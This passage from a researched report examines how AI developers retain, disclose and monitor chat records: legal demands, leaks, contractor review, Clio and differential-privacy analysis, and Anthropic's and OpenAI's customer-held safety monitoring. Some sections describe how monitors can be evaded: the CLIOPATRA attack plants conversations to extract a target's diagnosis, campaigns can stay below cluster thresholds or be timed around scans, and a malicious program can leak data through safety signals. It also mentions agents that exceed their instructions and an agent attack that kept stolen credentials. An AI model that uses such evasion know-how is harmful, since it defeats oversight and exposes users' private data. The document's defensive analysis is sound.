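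OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that in August OpenAI told the court it had not violated a preservation order. By September, the Times had asked for a ruling on the case without a trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*. OpenAI's chronology runs to 30 October and mentions no decision on sanctions, although it mostly records the company's successes.

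The motion shows that deleting data can also be risky. Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal rules for civil cases, a court can act against a party that should have expected a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. A developer that deletes data after 30 days therefore needs a way to suspend deletion, and the lawyers who decide when to suspend it may know little about safety monitoring.

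People in smaller disputes can ask for records too. In April, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers on how to serve a subpoena for a user's data. OpenAI says it will notify the user where it legally can. It may object if a lawyer seeks an opponent's data without first trying to get it from the opponent.

### Demands from police and governments

American police can often get account details, such as a name, email address and payment information, with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, they need a search warrant or its equivalent to get users' conversations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may also disclose data without legal process to prevent a death or serious injury. Police outside the United States often have to request data through a treaty or another arrangement between governments.

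An agency that is not ready to apply for a warrant can send a preservation request, which requires the company to keep an account's existing records but does not require it to disclose them. OpenAI will keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. Under a 30-day retention window, a transcript preserved on its 29th day could therefore survive until its 209th. Police would have a month to notice an account and then up to six months to get a warrant.

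The companies' reports show that demands are growing quickly. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives only the number of requests received. The numbers in brackets are requests in which the company disclosed data.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
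| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT's growth probably explains part of this, and police may also have learned that chat records are available. OpenAI still disclosed content from only 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, compared with the 20 million conversations in the publishers' sample. The harm to each person may be greater, though, because police receive the conversations of a named suspect, while the publishers' sample contains masked conversations from strangers.

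Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in late 2025. It encourages agencies that want a business customer's data to ask the business first, so investigators interested in the bank's employee would ideally start with the bank. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, had no later report on government requests.

The figures for national security demands are nearly useless because American law lets companies publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

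Investigators who have the text of a conversation can seek a warrant to find out who wrote it. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known American warrant of this kind for ChatGPT. Homeland Security agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT, including a harmless request involving Sherlock Holmes. The agents asked OpenAI for information about the person who had typed those prompts.

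A developer can answer such a warrant only if it has kept the text and can search it. If several people typed the same prompt, the search could also expose someone innocent. OpenAI's policy, which took effect in January 2026, requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". That may give the company grounds to resist warrants based only on a prompt, although a judge could disagree.

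For ChatGPT subscribers, keeping safety logs for less time would do little to limit these demands. OpenAI keeps each conversation in a subscriber's history until the subscriber deletes it, so police can usually find more in that history than in a 30-day log.

### Should conversations be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for an "AI privilege", which would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects those with a lawyer or doctor. People ask chatbots for legal and medical advice, often because they cannot afford a professional. If courts can read those conversations, people may hold back details needed for good advice.

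The main objection is that a privilege protects a relationship with a professional who has duties to the client and can lose a licence for breaking them. A chatbot has no licence, and its developer's terms may allow staff to read the text. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since a privilege would spare it expensive demands like the Times's.

By early 2026, American courts had reached different results on whether people's chats with AI were protected from disclosure in legal cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her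 ChatGPT material. He relied on a separate rule that protects work people do to prepare for a lawsuit, and treated ChatGPT as a tool she had used for that work.

Under Rakoff's reasoning, terms that let a developer keep and review conversations for safety monitoring also make it harder for users to claim that those conversations were confidential. A new law could fix this by protecting conversations even if the developer monitors them. It would probably need an exception for people planning crimes, like the one in attorney-client privilege, and it would not stop someone who stole the records from reading them.

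### Leaks

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz could not tell whether someone else had found it first.

404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets* described how Google indexed nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that summer. Users had shared these conversations through public links and ticked a box that let search engines find them. Many probably did not understand what the box did, and OpenAI removed the feature.

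In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, but no prompts or answers, because Mixpanel had never held them. Zero data retention (ZDR) would not have protected these customers, since it does not cover account details.

A larger leak in early 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives users access to models from several developers. A researcher told 404 Media that he could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people because the app's maker had misconfigured its database. A model developer's retention rules do not protect against such a leak, because the app keeps a separate copy of the messages.

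None of these incidents involved abuse-monitoring logs like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are only indirect evidence of the risk to such logs. But they suggest that suppliers and careless configuration cause many leaks. A developer can reduce both risks by keeping monitoring records in one well-guarded place and sending as little as possible to other companies.

### Staff and contractors

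Far more people may read ordinary conversations to improve a model than to investigate misuse. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read a continuous stream of real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* explains that the contractors summarise what a user wanted and then rate several possible answers from one to seven. OpenAI uses the ratings for changes such as making ChatGPT less flattering and reducing its use of emojis.

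The contractors see a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include personal details and sometimes a location, but they do not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that a privacy filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations.

404 Media also asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI did not answer directly. After the story appeared, it pointed to a page saying that people may review content to "improve model performance". That sentence discloses the practice, but few subscribers would learn from it that hundreds of contractors were reading conversations every day.

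The setting that permits this review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off does not protect earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

Other companies have had similar problems. Meta's contractors said they could see users' real names and other private details in chatbot conversations (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reported that two of them had seen selfies. 404 Media has also reported that contractors review the prompts and images of Microsoft Copilot users.

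Contracting firms are another security risk. Mercor, which processes payments for Project Lily's reviewers, suffered a data breach, and Meta stopped working with it in April 2026. International Business Times Australia says the incident had no connection with Project Lily.

Safety review at Anthropic is narrower, and the company logs each access. The log helps catch an employee who opens a former partner's conversations, but only after the employee has read them. It works best if someone outside the review team checks it regularly. Making the text unreadable to staff is a stronger protection. OpenAI promised this to its Zero Data Retention customers in August 2026, with an exception for suspected child abuse images, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI*.

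### What a longer window adds to the risk

If traffic is constant, a thief who copies an entire 90-day store gets three times as many records as one who copies a 30-day store. If traffic is growing by 40% every three months, as Google's API traffic recently did, the ratio is about 2.7 because the older months hold fewer records.

The number of people affected grows more slowly, because many of the same people use the service every month. For them, the main change is that a thief gets three months of their conversations instead of one. That could be considerably worse, since the thief may be able to follow a divorce or an illness from beginning to end.

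A short retention period offers less protection against an intruder who stays than against one who copies the store once. A thief who copies the whole store on the first day and then each new record for 60 days would obtain 90 days of records from a 30-day store and 150 days from a 90-day store. The longer period would expose only two-thirds more, compared with three times as much in a single copy, so a developer also needs to detect intruders quickly.

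Lawsuits make the comparison even harder. A court can order a developer to stop deleting records, as Wang did, and records then accumulate until the court lifts the order. The developer's chosen retention period determines only how much is already stored when the order arrives.

### Do people change what they write?

There is reasonable evidence that people avoid some subjects when they think someone may be watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) studied 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles and found that views fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in June 2013. Most of these readers were presumably just curious. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the news, and it concerned government surveillance rather than a company's safety checks.

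An experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), *It's Only a Computer*, is closer to a chatbot user's situation. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. This suggests that people may become more guarded if they learn that an employee can read their conversations, although talking to a person live differs from knowing that someone might read a transcript later.

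People who do not know about human review have no reason to hold back. In some of the Project Lily conversations, users asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential. Many users may not realise that human review happens, so ChatGPT's popularity is poor evidence that they accept it.

Businesses read the terms more carefully, and some change their behaviour. The ARC Prize Foundation kept its secret puzzles away from Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule. After the 2025 preservation order, Willison, a software developer, predicted that API customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order did not affect. He gave no figures, and neither example shows how much an ordinary employee at the bank would hold back.

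A developer could check whether a new retention rule discourages honest users by comparing the subjects customers raise before and after the change. If questions about health or legal trouble fell sharply while other traffic stayed the same, that would be a sign that it does. The developer would need only a count for each subject, so nobody would have to read the conversations.

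## What can aggregate statistics show without anyone reading conversations?

Aggregate statistics can show a developer what people use its models for, which subjects are growing and whether many accounts are doing the same thing. They are a poor way to find one person who misuses a model, and strong privacy protection makes finding that person nearly impossible. The developer still needs the text of each conversation to produce the statistics, though perhaps only briefly.

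### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's tool for this work is Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that starts with a random sample of conversations:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and extracts features such as its language and the user's request. It describes the request in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, locations and other identifying details.
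2. Another model converts each description into 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of 50 descriptions from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
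5. A model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the software removes those that contain private information.

If a subscriber asks Claude to improve a résumé, the analyst sees only a cluster about job applications and its size. A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also groups them into broader categories.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At that price, a service handling a trillion tokens a day would pay almost $500,000 a day to process everything, which is a good reason to process only a sample.

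### How accurate are the clusters?

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set covering 18 harmful subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about these subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

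In both tests, Clio already had the list of subjects, so the scores do not measure how well it discovers new kinds of misuse. When Clio generated its own categories, the researchers judged most of them sensible but gave no comparable score.

Staff also checked the descriptions of 200 real conversations and found that 96% were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the description left some of them out. In those cases, the model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is more useful to a safety team than the reverse.

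### The abuse Anthropic found

Clio has helped Anthropic find groups of accounts that were working together. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating. Another group used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A third group was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts.

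These cases are weaker evidence for anonymous statistics than they first appear, because when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy rating, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In all three cases, staff with permission to read flagged conversations reviewed the suspicious cluster. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

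A developer could also use averages for each cluster of conversations to find where its safety classifiers make mistakes, without knowing who wrote the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning Claude rated its conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

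Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and sampling makes such behaviour even harder to find. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a week, analyses a random million and drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A campaign would need about 5,000 conversations that week for the sample to include 50 of them on average. Anthropic keeps its number of clusters secret because attackers could use it to estimate how large a campaign can grow before it gets a cluster of its own.

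Clio also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements. If the bank has such an agreement, the activity of a thief using its credentials may never appear in the results.

### Can a summary reveal someone's secrets?

Outside safety work, Anthropic does not give its employees access to raw conversations through Clio or analyse any individual or customer, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections by having a model look for private information in an analysis of 5,000 conversations. The model found it in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

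The model had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples. Its 1.5% figure for descriptions is only approximate, because it is smaller than the model's 2% error rate on that test. The test also did not include anyone deliberately trying to extract private information.

That risk matters more now that Anthropic shares the results with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude's use. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, all from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. METR studied Claude Code before and after a model release. Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it, and later published the aggregate data.

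Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public dataset, and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker then added conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's summary reveal the target's diagnosis.

When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker confidently identified the diagnosis in 17% of the target conversations and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the figure was about 65%, with one error. In a later test, the standard privacy check caught none of the 163 clusters that revealed a diagnosis and gave more than half of them its best rating.

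The attack was much less effective in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it worked on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic's outside auditors had reported that they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published results. Both findings could be correct, because an attacker might have to plant very many conversations to affect the real system.

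A minimum group size prevents many accidental disclosures, but it also hides a lone offender for the same reason. OpenAI's usage study, for example, published only results that covered at least 100 users. This minimum doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker could control 99 of the accounts and infer what the remaining user did. Even without an attacker, if all 100 people in a group asked about the same illness, anyone who knows that a colleague is in the group learns that the colleague asked about it.

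### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the condition as:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

*M* is the process that produces the published result, *x* and *x′* are datasets that differ in one record, and *E* is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, set to zero in the examples here.

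Suppose the record is everything one account did. In *x* the account misused the model, and in *x′* it did only harmless work. An investigator has a test that examines the published result and decides whether the account is guilty. If *E* contains every result that makes the test find the account guilty, the probability on the left is the test's detection rate and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate. At ε = 1, with 0.1% false alarms:

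detection rate ≤ e × 0.1% = 2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%

This limit holds for every classifier, even if the investigator knows a lot about the account from other sources. If one account in a million belongs to an attacker, the investigator would flag at least 370,000 innocent accounts, on average, for each attacker found. Alerts about individual customers therefore cannot be useful under this kind of protection.

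The calculation assumes that the guarantee covers replacing one account's data with different data. Liu and colleagues instead define it for adding or removing a record, so a replacement counts as two changes. Under their definition, the limit would be e² times the false-alarm rate, or 0.74%, which is still far too low to be useful.

The limit rises quickly when several accounts work together, because each one can change the result:

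| Accounts in the campaign | Highest possible detection rate with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 or more | Almost no limit |

Real tests may do much worse than this. Suppose 2,000 accounts normally ask for help with fake login pages each week, and the developer publishes the weekly count with ε = 1. The noise would typically change the count by only one or two. A campaign of 500 new accounts would be obvious, but ordinary weekly variation would probably hide a campaign of seven.

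Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. After seven weekly results at ε = 1, the total is 7, and the limit on detecting a single account has almost disappeared. To keep the total at 1 for a year, the developer would have to set ε to about 0.02 for each weekly result. The noise in the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 74 accounts, but the campaign of 500 would still be detectable.

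### What the guarantee costs

Urania, from Google Research, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it forms clusters and when it counts their members. For each conversation, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's summary using only the most common keywords.

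The table shows how many topics from an ordinary, Clio-like analysis remained in Urania's results. Each total is the sum of the ε used at every step, including building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics retained |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not tell which subjects disappeared. They attribute much of the loss to the clustering method, so a better method might preserve more clusters.

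The remaining summaries could also be too vague for a safety team. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania put the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Even so, a language model comparing the two systems preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. The researchers suspect people would be more likely than the model to notice the missing detail. A new kind of misuse would be especially easy to overlook if the keyword list had no word for it.

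The strongest setting in the table, ε = 5, is still weaker than the ε = 1 example. At ε = 5, the formula allows a detection rate of up to 15% with a 0.1% false alarm rate. Urania also protects single conversations rather than whole accounts, so someone with ten conversations in the data could have ten times the total ε. The guarantee may therefore give heavy users very little protection.

Noise can still make a particular attack less accurate when the formal guarantee is weak. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25. Between 15% and 51% of the diagnoses it extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Kairouz helped write both papers, so an independent test would be useful.

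Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests to create or edit images with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The method can therefore work outside a laboratory, although finding misuse is harder than studying popular uses.

*SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with a formal guarantee, including an improved version of Urania. According to the paper, most earlier work publishes a separate noisy count for each attribute. A safety team might then see that requests for fake login pages and requests in Portuguese had both risen, but not whether they were the same requests.

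### When can the developer delete the text?

Clio needs the full transcript only for the first step, when Haiku writes a description of the conversation. The later steps use the descriptions, so a developer could process each conversation as soon as it ended and then delete the text. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, this would replace about 4 kilobytes of text with a description of about 400 bytes.

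Anthropic runs Clio on stored conversations. The samples in Tamkin and colleagues' study covered one to three weeks, so keeping conversations for 30 days would have been long enough if the company ran each analysis promptly.

A developer should not treat the descriptions as anonymous. In Annamalai and colleagues' tests, Haiku's descriptions of invented medical conversations included the person's disease 49% of the time and their gender 53%. Urania's guarantee covers only the published output, not the original text or the descriptions. The developer could delete the descriptions after forming the clusters and keep only the cluster summaries and counts for longer.

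As with Magnet's checklists, a developer that has deleted the text cannot search it for a kind of misuse it learns about later. If it has also deleted the links between descriptions and accounts, it cannot tell whom to investigate.

Clio forms new clusters in each analysis, so a cluster about business documents in March may not cover the same requests as a similar one in April. A developer that wants to track trends reliably should also count conversations in a fixed set of categories before it deletes the text.

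## Can a developer monitor records that it cannot read?

A developer can use software to search records that none of its employees can read, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun offering this to business customers. But the developer will find it harder to spot an attack that runs through several customers' accounts, and when it suspects a customer, it may have to rely on that customer to investigate itself. The customer's privacy depends mainly on who controls the software that decrypts the records and what that software can send out, which neither company has fully explained.

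### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, the customer keeps the monitoring records in its own cloud account and Anthropic supplies the software that searches them. Help Net Security reported that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, worked with Anthropic on the design for months.

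Suppose the bank joins and an employee asks Claude about a contract. Claude answers as usual, and live classifiers still check the exchange. The system then writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage. The record may include the prompt, the answer and Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank holds the keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies.

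Monitoring software later examines many of these records together for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a recent attack on about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

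If the software finds a problem, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that lists the kind of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but none of their text. The bank's security team reviews the transcripts and has seven calendar days to respond, as Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also gets an alert and some metadata, but it cannot open the transcripts.

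According to Exame, the system stores the records in a format that even the bank's own staff cannot read directly. Anthropic may have chosen this format to stop customers from copying Claude's hidden reasoning. To read an exchange, the security team would have to use its ID number to find it in the bank's own application logs. If the bank keeps no such logs, it could receive an alert about a conversation that nobody can read.

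Reports differ on how long customers must keep the records. In September, The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. In November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic still required 30 days of storage for its Mythos and Fable models. Metz's account is later and more specific, so 30 days is probably the minimum, and customers can keep the records longer. "Zero data retention" under EFS therefore means that Anthropic keeps nothing, but the bank must keep the records for 30 days.

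Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the software would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Anthropic has not said how often it scans or how far back each scan goes. An attacker can now guess that a scan covers at most 30 days of data for most customers, which is enough to plan a slower campaign.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version, the cloud provider runs the software and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic presumably runs the software on its own platform.

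On Anthropic's platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the main interface for developers. It does not cover uploaded files, batch jobs, code-execution containers or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the customer's agents. Anthropic stores that data itself, so these exclusions limit customers' privacy more than Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic says it keeps batch results for 29 days and agent sessions until the customer deletes them. EFS also excludes workspaces set up for American health-privacy law, so a hospital may have to let Anthropic hold its records.

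Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content could be a larger gap. If it still applies under EFS, Anthropic could end up holding the bank's text again after a false alarm from a live classifier. The bank's lawyers should ask about this before they sign.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, reading, writing and transfer. A bank that processes a billion tokens a day would store about 120 gigabytes of text over 30 days, which would cost $2.40 a month at the price used earlier. If the software read the whole store every day from outside the bank's cloud, it would also transfer 3.6 terabytes a month, which would cost about $320 at a typical $90 per terabyte. The bank would pay $30,000 a month for Claude even at only $1 per million tokens, so Turow is probably right to call the storage fees "immaterial".

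### The rollout

On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. Customers could use Amazon or Google storage, but Anthropic had not yet added support for Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available during the autumn.

Anthropic offers temporary zero data retention only for a customer's own internal business applications, so a software company that sells a product built on Fable needs separate terms. AWS will end this arrangement for Bedrock customers on 31 December, which gave them 38 days from the start of the beta to set up their storage and keys.

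Customers should also check which protections they have turned on. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A bank that chose only the first would hold its own records, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, 13 days before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's system also searches for patterns across related interactions. For customers with zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is developing another option in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

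When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets a safety signal containing only a category and a severity. For example, OpenAI might learn that the bank's account had triggered a severe cyber alert without learning what anyone had asked. It can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, can send OpenAI the relevant text.

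OpenAI has not explained how its software reads content on a customer's machines. The bank might run the software itself, which would keep the text inside the bank but give a dishonest customer a copy of the detector to study. Or it might send old conversations back to OpenAI for each check. That would protect the detector, but confidential text would leave the bank's network each time.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. A search found no public copy, though OpenAI may have published one or given it only to customers. In August, The Next Web pointed out that until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check OpenAI's main claim, that it can trace these patterns without any employee reading the content. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, noted that OpenAI had also said little about false alarms.

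OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Where the content is | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI is in development |
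| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if OpenAI stores the content |
| Who runs the analysis | Cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude; presumably Anthropic elsewhere | OpenAI's automated systems; location not explained |
| What the customer receives | Kind of harm, case status and transcript IDs | Full alert |
| What the developer receives | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
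| Who reviews the text | Customer | Customer, unless it shares the text with OpenAI |
| Required storage | Reportedly 30 days | Not stated |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | Rollout under way since September |

Both systems require someone to keep the text for a while and the developer's software to read it, even though the companies earlier disagreed about retention.

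### What a customer's key protects

Customer-managed keys protect stored records but still let monitoring software read the text. In a typical cloud system, the storage service encrypts each record with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key controlled by the customer. To read a record, the monitoring software sends a request to the customer's key service to decrypt the record's key. The key service logs the request, and the customer can refuse future requests by changing its settings.

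A thief who copies the storage gets only unreadable data. But once the monitoring software has the key, the text sits unencrypted in the memory of the machine running that software. An operator who controls the machine might be able to copy the text or replace the software with a version that copies it. The bank's log would show that the software opened a record, but not what happened to the text afterwards.

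Computing on data while it stays encrypted is possible but still far too slow for a large language model. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which isolates the software from the machine's operator.

### How confidential computing and attestation work

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory that a program uses and prevents other software on the machine, including the operator's, from reading it. Attestation lets a customer check which program is running there before sending it anything. The process usually works like this:

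1. The developer builds the program and calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The server loads the program into isolated memory, and the processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in isolated memory and releases the public key.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the public key. It signs with a secret built into the chip, which the customer can trace to the manufacturer. A graphics processor that runs part of the work produces a similar statement.
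5. The customer's software checks the signatures, confirms that the statement is recent, and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its data with the public key and sends it. Only the program in isolated memory can decrypt it.

A monitoring system can use the same process to protect stored records. The bank's key service would unlock a record only for a program that had passed the check in step 5.

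Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is trustworthy. If the approved program emails every prompt to its developer, the check will still succeed. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash.

That inspector should pay particular attention to what the program can send out. If a safety signal contains one of 16 categories and one of four severities, there are 64 possible signals, and each can carry at most six bits. A malicious program would need about 53,000 signals to smuggle out the employee's 40-kilobyte exchange, or somewhat fewer if it compressed the text. It would need only 43 to send a 256-bit encryption key. A small, fixed set of signals therefore protects documents well but short secrets less well, unless the system also limits how many signals the program can send. Adding a free-text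 explanation to the signal would remove most of this protection.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

Private Inference is OpenAI's attempt to hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a limited test on 25 November. OpenAI had shown the system at DevDay, its developer conference, and had expected to release a preview in the autumn. OpenAI combines Private Inference and Private Safety Processing in a set of business products called Private Intelligence.

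This goes further than EFS or Private Safety Processing alone. In an ordinary request, the developer's servers must decrypt the prompt for the model to answer it, and the customer trusts the developer not to copy it. With confidential computing, the customer could check the software before sending the prompt.

IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI had not named the customers in the test, a launch date or a price. OpenAI has not published the design either, so it is not public where the safety checks run. The live checks, including OpenAI's activation probes, almost certainly have to run inside the isolated environment, because sending the text elsewhere would defeat the purpose of isolating it. Private Safety Processing could search the customer's stored records later, perhaps in a separate isolated environment.

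### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple and Google already use similar technology for phone features. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes every version of the server software in a public log, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. Apple's staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, and the servers can send out only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, inside isolated environments that the user's device checks before it connects.

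Apple's system deletes each request after answering it, and an outside company relays the traffic so that Apple does not see the user's network address. This makes it hard for anyone, including a safety team, to link one person's requests. For safety monitoring, however, OpenAI has to link the bank's requests over days or weeks and attach the resulting alert to an account. Apple's record is therefore good evidence that a company can run private AI services for a very large number of users, but not that it can also find an attacker who spreads requests over time.

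Isolation seems to slow computing only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of language models with the protection switched on and off. For most typical requests, the protection reduced performance by less than 7%, and the reduction was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics chip. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown could differ for a frontier model spread across many chips. For OpenAI, a shortage of suitable machines may be a bigger problem than their speed. The project's leader, Shekar, said the company was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity so that it could expand the test.

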